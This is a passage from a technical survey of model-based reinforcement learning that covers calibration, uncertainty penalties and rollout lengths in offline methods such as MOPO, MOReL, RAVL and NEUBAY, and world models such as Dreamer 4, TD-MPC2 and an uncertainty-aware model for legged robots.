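Better calibration can help planning. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that correcting a model's predicted probabilities improved the performance of several algorithms. *HopCast* (2025) reports multi-step predictions that are more accurate and better calibrated than those of probabilistic ensembles, whether the ensembles carried forward an average, a refitted Gaussian or separate particles. Vuong and Tran keep their simulated trajectories short, partly because they cannot guarantee that their uncertainty estimates are calibrated. In their pendulum test, errors in the estimated value grew quickly with the horizon even when the one-step error was small.

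*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also points out that a model can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in rare, dangerous situations. Suppose 99% of situations are ordinary, and in these 68.5% of true values lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. In the remaining 1%, where the robot is close to falling, only 18.5% of true values do. The overall coverage is exactly 68%, so a test on all the data would not reveal the problem.

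The same survey warns that shorter rollouts are not always safer. If a robot's current action will cause a collision in eight steps, a five-step rollout will miss it, and the agent has to rely on its value function to anticipate it.

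## Penalties and long rollouts when no new data can be collected

When an agent can still collect data, errors in its model tend to be temporary, because acting on a wrong prediction reveals the mistake. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as driving logs or medical records, so it cannot visit regions where the model may be wrong and correct it. Errors stay in the model throughout training, and every policy update can exploit them.

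Most offline methods are pessimistic, meaning they lower the estimated return of plans that rely on uncertain predictions. Unlike a limit on the policy itself, this penalty lets a plan go outside the data if the predicted gain outweighs it.

### MOPO's penalised reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, kept MBPO's short branched rollouts but changed the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

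where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ determines how much the error counts.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the true return. If the model generates one next state in place of the real environment, the expected return changes by γ times the difference between the average value of the predicted next states and that of the real ones. Adding up these differences along a model rollout gives the exact gap between predicted and true return. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the values of two states differ by at most r_max/(1 − γ). So if u(s, a) is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and real next states, and λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), the penalised return in the model never exceeds the true return.

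The penalty can reverse a delivery robot's choice of route, for example. On its familiar route, the robot earns 1 per step, or 100 in total at γ = 0.99. The model predicts 1.2 per step on another route, or 120 in total. Only the first move onto that route is uncertain, and λ is 0.99 × 120 = 118.8.

| Uncertainty u of the first move | Penalty | Penalised return of the new route | Chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
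| 0 | 0 | 120 | New |
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 108.1 | New |
| 0.2 | 23.8 | 96.2 | Familiar |

The penalty at u = 0.2 corresponds to the worst case, in which the robot has a 20% chance of ending up somewhere it can never receive reward again. The choice changes at u = 0.17.

Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return. Let η(π) be the true return of a policy π, and let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along its model rollouts. Then for every policy π,

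η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε_u(π).

The factor 2 appears because the model may underestimate π's return by λε_u(π), and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. The policy that gathered the data should have a small ε_u, so π̂ should do nearly as well as that policy or better. But the guarantee is useful only if the model is very accurate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.001 at every step permits a loss of about 20 out of a possible 100. An error of 0.01 permits a loss of 198, which is more than any policy could lose.

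An agent cannot calculate the true error, so MOPO estimates it with the largest standard deviation that any member of its ensemble predicts. An engineer tunes λ. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that a provably correct penalty is possible in principle, but for any action outside the data it would have to be about as large as the highest possible value. Such a penalty would rule out almost every departure from recorded behaviour.

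The practical version let policies outperform the best trajectories in their data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward, MBPO scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. When they changed the task for a four-legged ant from running straight ahead to running at an angle, the best recorded trajectory scored 2,312, MBPO scored 14, and MOPO scored 2,531.

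### MOReL's absorbing state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a boundary instead of charging a graded penalty. Their method has four steps:

1. Train four dynamics networks on the dataset.
2. For a given state and action, find the largest distance between the mean predictions of any two networks. If it exceeds a threshold, treat the pair as unknown.
3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.
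4. Train a policy in the changed model.

If the robot's first move onto the new route is unknown and κ is 1.2, the route's estimated return falls from 120 to −117.6. The robot therefore stays on the familiar route even if the disagreement is barely above the threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a graded penalty has an advantage here because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

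The guarantee for MOReL separates errors inside the known region from the cost of avoiding the unknown one. Let α be the largest total variation distance between model and reality for known pairs. Let T be the number of steps before the best possible policy first does something unknown in the real environment. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the starting states are known, and the planner finds the best policy in the changed model, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

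4γR_max α/(1 − γ)² + 2R_max E[γ^T]/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, the first term is 39,600 αR_max. No two returns can differ by more than 200 R_max, so the bound is informative only if α is below about 0.005. The second term is 121 R_max if the best policy reaches the unknown region after 50 steps, but only 1.3 R_max if it takes 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on the second term by more than a logarithmic factor, because that part of the loss comes from what the dataset leaves out.

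In the MOReL experiments, the learner without the HALT state did well at first, but its real return fell after a few hundred policy updates on three of four simulated robots. With the HALT state, the real return rose almost steadily, and the model never substantially overestimated it. The return still depended heavily on the quality of the data. On the ant, MOReL reached 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from random actions.

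The table gives average scores for the half-cheetah, hopper and walker on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. As before, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Dataset | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 20 | 39 |
| Medium | 15 | 29 | 72 |
| Mixed | 40 | 53 | 61 |
| Medium-expert | 24 | 44 | 86 |

With its penalty, MOPO had a better average than MBPO on every kind of data. It did better than MBOP and MOPP, offline planners that search around recorded behaviour, on random and mixed data, but worse on the other two kinds. This suggests that a penalised model makes better use of varied data, while imitation is safer when the data contain one good way of acting.

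MOReL's lead over MOPO may not be real. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out that MOReL's scores come from a later version of the datasets, which contains better behaviour. MOReL averages 64.4 on that version, while *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists an average of 70.3 for MOPO, about twice MOPO's original score.

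### Which uncertainty to penalise

Lu and colleagues compared six uncertainty penalties. In their most demanding test, they trained policies in a model without a penalty and selected those whose return the model overestimated most. They replayed the predicted trajectories in the simulator, one step at a time, to measure the true error of each prediction. The table shows the rank correlation between this error and four of the penalties.

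| Penalty | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the pooled prediction | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| One member compared with the others (M2AC) | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The pooled standard deviation, which combines the members' predicted noise with their disagreement, did best on both robots. When Lu and colleagues tested models on recordings from other policies, its correlation with the error on the half-cheetah was 0.82, so the penalty was less reliable for exploited predictions, which are the most important to catch.

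The penalties also measured something different from distance to the data. Lu and colleagues tested how well each penalty identified the worst 10% of predictions and the 10% of states and actions furthest from the dataset. They scored each penalty by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The pooled standard deviation scored 0.90 for the worst predictions and 0.79 for the most distant points. Some points far from the data therefore had accurate predictions and low penalties. A planner that penalises uncertainty can use these points, which a distance penalty would exclude.

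Prediction errors within a rollout often came in isolated spikes, after which the rollout returned to plausible states. Lu and colleagues concluded that longer rollouts are usable if the penalty on these spikes is large enough. Their method averaged 49.0 on D4RL with 20-step rollouts, the pooled standard deviation as the penalty, and the same rule for setting the penalty's weight on every dataset. MOPO, which uses one or five steps, averaged 34.2 in their implementation. Searching for the best settings separately on each dataset raised their method's average to 65.2. On the hopper's medium dataset, the best settings found were 42-step rollouts and a penalty weight of 37, and the score rose from 17 to 69.

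Later methods introduce pessimism in other ways. MOBILE penalises disagreement between the ensemble's members about the updated value of an action, and SUMO penalises distance from the nearest recorded transitions. RAMBO has no penalty, but trains its model to predict worse results for the current policy. On the newer D4RL datasets, MOBILE averages 80.0, SUMO 81.5 and RAMBO 68.9.

### Edge-of-reach states

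All these methods are based on the assumption that offline planning fails because of errors in the model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator and changing nothing else. An exact model has no uncertainty, so every penalty becomes zero and all the penalty methods become the same algorithm. The table compares this algorithm, run in the exact simulator, with MOBILE, run in its learned model. Results are averaged over medium, mixed and medium-expert data.

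| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | Any penalty method, exact model |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 85 | 76 |
| Hopper | 108 | 32 |
| Walker | 98 | 8 |

Short rollouts can make the agent rely on the values of states it never updates. Suppose the dataset covers cells 0 to 5 of a corridor, the agent moves one cell per step, and each rollout starts in a recorded cell and lasts three steps. A rollout can reach cell 8 only on its last step, so the agent never tries an action there and never updates the value of cell 8, but it still uses that value to update the value of cell 7. Sims and colleagues use the term "edge-of-reach" for states that some policy can reach at the final step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier.

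If γ = 0.99, all rewards are zero and the value of cell 8 starts at 50, the updates raise the values of cells 7 and 6 to 49.5 and 49.0, and that of cell 5, which is in the data, to 48.5. The policy then heads for cell 8. Low initial values do less harm because the policy avoids the states that have them. In a neural network the problem can grow, since raising the values of nearby states can also raise the value of the edge state, which no experience corrects. The hallucinated values in BorderWorld spread in a similar way, but they came from impossible states predicted by the model, while every predicted state here is real.

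Sims and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a two-dimensional environment where each action moves the agent by a chosen amount. With exact dynamics and rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, value estimates grew without limit, and the final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary edge state regardless of reward. Supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states completely solved the problem, even though it changed the values at only 0.4% of the states visited during training.

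Learned models also showed signs of the same failure. Without a penalty, value estimates on the walker's medium-expert dataset rose so high that the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million to justify them. The predicted rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones. Bootstrapping from untrained values could explain this growth, but exploitation of the predicted rewards could not.

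Model uncertainty usually rises with distance from the data, and edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, so a penalty on uncertainty also discourages the policy from heading for them. Sims and colleagues found that high uncertainty and edge-of-reach states were correlated, and they think that steering the policy away from these states is the main reason such penalties work on D4RL. If so, a better model could make a penalty method perform worse, because it would shrink the penalty without correcting the values of those states.

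Their own method, RAVL, drops the penalty on model uncertainty and trains several value networks. It updates each one towards

r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′),

the lowest of the networks' estimates for the next state. The networks disagree most about edge states because they have not been trained there, so the minimum is lowest where the estimate is least reliable. Averaged over the same nine datasets, RAVL scored 94 with learned models and 96 with exact ones. Sims and colleagues caution that models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. In tasks where the model is worse, an agent may need both kinds of protection.

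### NEUBAY: one possible world per rollout

RAVL keeps rollouts short and makes the value estimates at their ends more pessimistic. Ni, Derman and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and uses rollouts so long that the value estimate at the end hardly matters.

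The motivating example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines. The dataset contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's models disagree roughly ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. If the penalty is large enough, an agent always pulls the first arm, whatever the second one pays.

Ni and colleagues instead train a policy with memory on many possible versions of the second arm. The policy learns to try the unknown arm briefly and then commit to the better one. Suppose it tries the second arm 10 times out of 100 pulls and then chooses correctly. If that arm pays out 90% of the time, the agent collects about 90 payouts instead of the pessimistic agent's 50. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent collects about 46. The agent therefore risks losing about 4 payouts for a possible gain of about 40, provided that trying the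 arm is safe.

NEUBAY applies this idea to robots:

1. Train an ensemble of 100 dynamics networks on the dataset.
2. Pick one network at random, and pick a recorded trajectory up to a random time step.
3. Continue the trajectory with the current policy, using the same network for every prediction. The policy is a recurrent network, so its actions can depend on the whole history.
4. Stop when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found anywhere in the dataset, or when the episode ends.
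5. Update the policy and its value network on a mixture of real and predicted data, then return to step 2.

Like Hoang and Ngo's earlier method, NEUBAY combines one model per rollout with a policy that can learn which version of the environment it is in.

The long rollouts replace the penalty as protection against overestimated values. After H predicted steps, the target for the starting state is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards plus γ^H Q(s_H, a_H). At γ = 0.99, any error in the bootstrapped value Q is therefore multiplied by 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.61 after 50 and 0.007 after 500. Targets for states near the end of a long rollout still depend heavily on Q, but most of the others depend mainly on predicted rewards. Long rollouts reduce the effect of errors in Q but increase the effect of errors in the model, so they help only if the model stays accurate for hundreds of steps.

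Layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed length, makes this more plausible. Each NEUBAY network predicts the change in the state by multiplying k such features by a matrix of weights W. One step can change the state by at most √k‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so after H steps the predicted state is at most H√k‖W‖ from where it started. This bound grows linearly with H, while the general bound on compounding errors can grow exponentially. A prediction that stays within the bound can still be wrong. In a test on the half-cheetah, predictions without layer normalisation diverged within about ten steps, while those with it stayed bounded.

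### What NEUBAY achieved

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. The two locomotion benchmarks use simulated running and walking robots, Adroit uses a robotic hand, and AntMaze uses an ant that must find its way through a maze.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
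| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY scored below the best pessimistic method on all four averages, with a small gap on D4RL locomotion and a large one on AntMaze. It had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of these gains were statistically significant. The results show that an agent can do without explicit pessimism, but not that leaving it out is generally the better choice.

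Long rollouts were essential. By default, NEUBAY's limit on disagreement is the highest value found among the recorded transitions. Ni and colleagues also tried lower limits, each set so that a given share of the recorded transitions fell below it.

| Share of recorded transitions below the limit | Average score, D4RL locomotion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

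With a limit of 90%, one in ten recorded transitions would end a rollout. If predicted steps resembled independent draws from the dataset, a rollout would last about ten steps, and the bootstrapped value would keep a weight of about 0.9. The estimated values rose far above the policies' actual performance, as expected under the edge-of-reach explanation. Stopping earlier was therefore riskier for an agent without a penalty. MACURA also stops rollouts based on disagreement, but it caps them at ten steps, and its agent can correct bad values with new data.

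At the default limit, the longest rollouts reached 256 to 1,000 steps on nearly all tasks with 1,000-step episodes. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 20 lowered the D4RL average to 71.6, and reducing it to 5 lowered the average to 65.9. Removing the policy's memory made little difference on the locomotion tasks, where the average fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL. NEUBAY's success on these tasks seems to come mostly from its long rollouts and less from adapting to an unknown environment. But in the four mazes where it scored above zero, removing memory lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

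Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. A small penalty hardly changed the D4RL average, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied greatly between datasets. On the hopper's medium dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, but in the same four mazes, even the smallest penalty lowered the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

Two of NEUBAY's settings need tuning for each dataset, and Ni and colleagues chose them by the policy's score in the real environment. This is common practice, and they say the methods they compared against did the same. An engineer with only a fixed dataset cannot tune this way and would probably get lower scores than those reported in all these comparisons.

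### Which data favour a penalty

Ni and colleagues sorted their datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how many different states and actions it covers. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage.

This fits the bandit example. When the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it guarantees a poor result, and trying something else could gain much. When the data show one fairly good way of acting, the possible gain is smaller, and the ensemble was trained on little data about the alternatives. A penalty is then the better default, as the hopper's medium dataset shows, though the mazes are an exception. Ni and colleagues also suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings. A policy that learns by trying unfamiliar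 actions after deployment is unsuitable where a single bad action could injure someone.

Long rollouts and penalties can also work together. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dynamics model designed for rollouts that last a whole episode, up to 1,000 steps on the D4RL locomotion tasks, so a policy can be evaluated without bootstrapping. They report the first state-of-the-art results from full-length rollouts on both D4RL and NeoRL, using an uncertainty penalty. According to Ni and colleagues, ADM-v2 benefits most from long rollouts when the penalty is strong, and very long rollouts can reduce performance when it is weak. A penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors late in a rollout, whereas NEUBAY has to end the rollout before those errors become large.

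*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the number of predictions. Its method, MAC, uses a model that predicts the state at the end of a sequence of actions, so a rollout of a given length needs fewer steps and accumulates less error. To avoid exploiting the model's errors, MAC stays close to the data by drawing candidate action sequences from a policy that imitates it, then keeps the best. On datasets of up to 100 million transitions, Park and colleagues found that MAC outperformed other offline model-based methods, especially on tasks with long horizons.

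## Model uncertainty in latent and robotic world models

The offline methods above mostly predict named physical quantities, such as joint angles and velocities. A robot that sees through a camera instead has to learn a compact description of each image, called a latent state, and predict how that state changes. Models for legged robots also use a latent state, which summarises a history of sensor readings, because a single reading may not reveal that a foot is slipping. Researchers usually call a dynamics model of this kind a world model.

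### What changes when the state is learned

An encoder Φ turns an observation o_t into a latent state z_t = Φ(o_t), and the dynamics model f predicts z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t). To reach a goal that an image shows, a planner can look for the actions that minimise

‖z_{H+1} − z_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the encoded goal.

Distance to the data is harder to define in a latent space, because the scale of each coordinate is arbitrary. Suppose the nearest recorded state is at (0, 0), and a planner compares two candidates at (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first is closer. If the first coordinate is multiplied by 3 and the next layer divides it by 3, every prediction stays the same, but the distances become 3 and 2, so the second candidate is closer. A limit on distance, or on the disagreement between models, therefore depends on how training happened to scale the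 latent state.

Ensembles of models this large also need a lot of computation. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), has a dynamics model with 1.6 billion parameters. With its image encoder, it generates 21 frames per second on one graphics processor, just above the game's rate of 20. Running five such models in turn would reduce this to about four frames per second.

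Sharing most of the network and varying only its last part takes less compute. Brunzema and colleagues model uncertainty only in the last layer's weights, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary network. For a single output, the predicted variance is φᵀΣφ + σ², where φ contains the features from the earlier layers, Σ is the covariance of the uncertain weights and σ² is the noise variance. If the earlier layers give an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the predicted variance is the same for both.

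Singh measured the effect of sharing parameters in the quadruped model, whose five ensemble members have 89% of their parameters in common. Each member continued from its own predictions for 100 steps, and 46% of the true values fell within one standard deviation. With five independent networks the figure was 60%, still below the 68% that accurate uncertainty estimates would give. The comparison used only four held-out trajectories, and the independent ensemble had 3.5 times as many parameters.

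A latent state may also correspond to no real observation. An image of a block on a table might depend on only three numbers, for the block's position and angle, while the encoder describes it with hundreds. The latent states of real images then lie on a thin surface in the latent space, and a small step in most directions leaves it. An engineer could easily reject a joint angle outside its mechanical range, but can't recognize an impossible latent vector by looking at its values. Psenka and colleagues' planner, which adjusts predicted states directly, had this problem when an imperceptible change made the goal appear one step away. A planner that adjusts only the actions can also reach such states through the model's errors.

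### Imagined rollouts in Dreamer

The Dreamer agents train a policy inside a latent world model. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, encodes stored experience and starts a 15-step branched rollout in latent space from each encoded state. The agent keeps collecting data, so new experience can correct the model where the policy exploits its errors.

Rollouts this short leave much of the work to the value function. DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, so a value estimate after 15 steps still has a weight of 0.96. The agent blends targets of different lengths with the recursion

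R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}) + λR_{t+1}],

where a constant λ between 0 and 1 determines how much the longer targets count. STEVE also combines several lengths, but it takes the weights from the variance of its ensembles. Dreamer uses the same λ for every rollout, so a doubtful prediction counts as much as a reliable one.

Dreamer 4 learns offline, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first trains the world model and a cloned policy on the recordings. It then improves the policy in the model, with one rollout from each recorded context and a value function for rewards beyond the end. Its objective includes the penalty

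0.3 × KL(π ‖ π_prior),

averaged over the predicted states, where π_prior is a frozen copy of the cloned policy. If the new policy always chooses an action that the cloned policy gives a probability of 30%, the divergence is 1.2. For an action with a probability of 0.1% it is 6.9. Because the copy never changes, small updates cannot add up to a large departure without penalty, as they can in ME-TRPO.

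Hafner and colleagues filled half of each training batch with recordings in which the player completes one of the tasks, and the other half with a uniform sample of all play. The cloned policy learned only from the first half, and the dynamics model only from the second. If the dynamics model had also trained on the first half, it could have learned from too many successes and predicted that attempts usually succeed.

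A human player tested Dreamer 4's world model by attempting 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier Minecraft model, the player completed five, and the model generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

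Dreamer 4 crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 11% for a cloned policy built on a large pretrained vision-language model. It found a diamond in 0.7%, the first time an agent had done so without interacting with the game during training. Finding a diamond takes experienced human players about 24,000 actions, far beyond the horizon that a discount factor of 0.997 allows. Dreamer 4 follows a fixed sequence of shorter tasks, so no single prediction has to extend from the start of the game to the diamond.

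The overview *Reinforcement Learning* attributes this success to a more powerful model and to data large and diverse enough to make it accurate, though sampling is slower. Broad data thus serves much of the purpose of the uncertainty estimate in MOPO or MOReL. It helps only where the recordings are broad, and the agent has no way to detect where they are not.

### Short plans and pretrained features

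TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2023, searches for a new plan at every step instead of relying on a policy alone. It looks three steps ahead in latent space and scores each plan by

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃).

A learned policy supplies some of the candidate plans and the final action a₃. The method uses five value networks, which help limit overestimation, but only one dynamics model. The search can therefore still favour a latent state z₃ whose estimated value has not been corrected by real experience, much as edge-of-reach states cause errors for an offline agent.

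Other planners take their latent states from networks pretrained on large collections of images or video. DINO-WM keeps such an image encoder fixed and trains only a dynamics model on recorded behaviour. It plans with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, learns its encoder from internet video and its robot dynamics from a much smaller set of recordings. It also plans with CEM. Large movements are rare in the robot data, so it caps the size of each movement, which is a simple way to keep plans close to the data.

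| System | How it uses the model | What limits the harm from model errors |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Trains a policy | 15-step rollouts from stored states, new data |
| Dreamer 4 | Trains a policy | Broad data, KL penalty towards recorded behaviour |
| TD-MPC2 | Plans every action | Three-step plans, learned value and policy, replanning |
| DINO-WM | Plans towards a goal image | Sampling-based search, replanning |
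| V-JEPA 2 | Plans towards a goal image | Small movements, replanning, broad video data |

None of the five models estimates epistemic uncertainty about its dynamics. The Dreamer models predict random outcomes, but the spread of these predictions reflects variation in the recordings and does not necessarily grow where recordings are missing. The survey *World Models* (2026) points out that a single network tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

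Replanning corrects an error only if the robot can recover from it. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot planner in which an agent writes its own simulator program and fits it to experiments. Without explicit support for uncertainty, the agent still succeeded in 21 of 25 runs, sometimes because it looked for robust actions unprompted. But in a task with balloons that burst if they hit the ceiling, it succeeded in three of five runs, while the full system succeeded in all five. In one failed run, the agent relied on a predicted clearance of 15 millimetres, although its earlier predictions had been off by more than that. Five runs per task are few, but the results suggest that explicit support for uncertainty matters most for actions the robot cannot undo.

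### Gradient planners that leave the training data

Sampling many action sequences is slow, so researchers have tried to improve plans by gradient descent through the world model. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, examined why this works poorly with DINO-WM. They compared the distance to the goal that the model predicted for each plan with the distance that resulted when the simulator executed it. On 50 unseen maze problems, the gap between the two grew during gradient descent, as the plans kept improving in the model but hardly improved in the simulator. There was practically no gap when the plans were made with CEM.

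They considered two explanations. Gradient descent may lead the model into latent states it has never seen, or the model's gradients may be too irregular to follow. They tested a remedy for each:

- Online world modelling runs the gradient planner, executes its plans in the simulator, and retrains the model on what really happened. This adds data exactly where the planner goes.
- Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. It changes each recorded latent state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway.

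In symbols, the adversarial method minimises

max ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where the maximum is over changes δ_z and δ_a within a fixed size. The target z′ stays the same although the action has changed, so the model learns to respond smoothly to small changes. If the permitted changes are too large, it should also lose real effects of the action, and Agrawal and colleagues found that performance can then fall.

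The table gives success rates in per cent, with replanning for every method.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | With online world modelling | With adversarial world modelling | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Passing a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Two-link reaching arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

With adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Adding the planner's own trajectories to the training data helped only in the maze and did not shrink the gap between model and simulator. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient planning work. Three tasks and one way of collecting data seem a narrow basis for such a general claim, but the result is evidence against the idea that missing data is the whole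 problem, since a model can be accurate at a state and still have misleading gradients there.

CEM may resist model errors partly because it searches weakly. A weak search finds fewer plans that exploit the model's errors, but it also finds fewer good plans, so this resistance is of little use in high-dimensional tasks. On a problem with 48 action dimensions, predicting how a person's body moves, CEM did worse than the gradient planner at the longest horizon, even when the gradient planner used the original model.

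### An uncertainty penalty on real robots

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, applied MOPO's penalty to a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, and a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Their model, RWM-U, is the one whose software Singh later tested. It works as follows:

1. A recurrent network reads the last 32 sensor observations, which cover 0.64 seconds. Five small networks on top of it each predict the next observation.
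2. The model trains on its own eight-step predictions, using about 6 million recorded transitions, or 33 hours of robot time.
3. To train a policy, 4,096 rollouts start from recorded observations and run for 100 steps each, which is two seconds.
4. At every step, the reward falls by λ times the disagreement between the five predictions. The learner is PPO, which makes limited changes to the policy in each update.

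Li and colleagues needed much longer rollouts than MOPO's because the consequences of actions in walking take time to appear. They also found value-based learners such as SAC unreliable for legged robots.

The weight λ strongly affected how the robot behaved. At 0.2 the policy earned high rewards in the model, but the real robot walked unsteadily and often collided with things. At 2.0 it stood still or made small, useless movements. At 1.0 it walked well. In simulations with three robots and four kinds of data, Li and colleagues also compared their full method with MOPO, MBPO, a model-free offline method, and a version without the penalty. The full method did best overall, and its lead was clearest on the two walking robots, where methods without uncertainty estimates led to falls and collisions.

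For the hardware tests on the ANYmal, they kept the dataset at one million transitions and varied the share from the real robot.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, and a model-free policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. The best mixture clearly beat the data-collecting policy, but its lead over the simulator-trained policy was small given the reported spread of 0.03.

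The result was worse with more real data. Li and colleagues explain that the real robot rarely did anything risky, so its recordings contain few falls from which the model could learn what to avoid. The recordings also lack the contact labels that the simulator provides. Because the total amount of data was fixed, each real transition replaced a simulated one, so the effect of adding real data cannot be separated from the effect of removing simulated data.

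Singh's measurements help explain why the penalty can work with a badly scaled uncertainty estimate. The disagreement ranked the errors well, and λ can make up for a shortfall in its size, but only if the shortfall is the same at every horizon. Here it grew, and restoring the correct coverage would take a multiplier of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100. This growth matters less for MOPO's guarantee, which requires the penalty to cover the error of each single step, not the accumulated error.

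The flaws Singh found may also not apply to the robot experiments. Li told Singh that the published software is several revisions removed from the setup that trained the published model. Zymla and colleagues rebuilt the method and found the same general effect of the penalty in simulation. As λ increased, the gap between predicted and simulated returns shrank, and the predicted reward fell.

### Truncation while training the model

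MACURA and Infoprop use uncertainty to cut rollouts short when training a policy, while Zymla and colleagues use it to cut them short when training the world model. A policy's rollout contains new actions, so the dataset has no true outcome to compare with the prediction, and the policy can exploit an error that the uncertainty estimate misses. A rollout for training the model repeats recorded actions, and the recording contains the true state at every step. A poor stopping rule there wastes computation or makes the model less accurate, but the training loss still measures the errors in the steps before the cutoff.

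The method starts with 50 iterations of one-step training, followed by 10 iterations with full 32-step rollouts. At the end of this phase, it sets a fixed threshold equal to the typical disagreement at the second predicted step. After that, the model rolls out each batch until the average disagreement reaches the threshold, for at least 4 and at most 32 steps, and trains only on those steps.

The baselines included fixed rollouts of 8 and 32 steps and a reimplementation of RWM-U's training. On the ANYmal data, truncation matched the accuracy of 32-step training with 70% fewer arithmetic operations. Eight-step training matched it with 65% fewer, so most of the reduction comes from shorter rollouts. Truncation's advantage over eight-step training is in 160-step predictions, where its error was also lower than that of RWM-U's training (0.389 compared with 0.419). Truncation also sped up learning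 on a second dataset, from a simulated ant.

In a further test, Zymla and colleagues recorded the rollout lengths that the uncertainty rule had chosen during training, then trained new models with the same lengths but without the rule. The new models' results matched the original ones to within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore comes from moving gradually from short to long rollouts, and the uncertainty estimate is a way to find a good schedule without tuning one by hand. The baselines did not include a simple linear increase, like the one MBPO uses for its policy rollouts, so it remains open whether the estimate finds a better schedule than an engineer would guess.

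More accurate long-range predictions did not lead to better behaviour in their tests. When they trained walking policies with the uncertainty penalty, they saw no clear difference between the model trained with truncated rollouts and the one trained with fixed rollouts.
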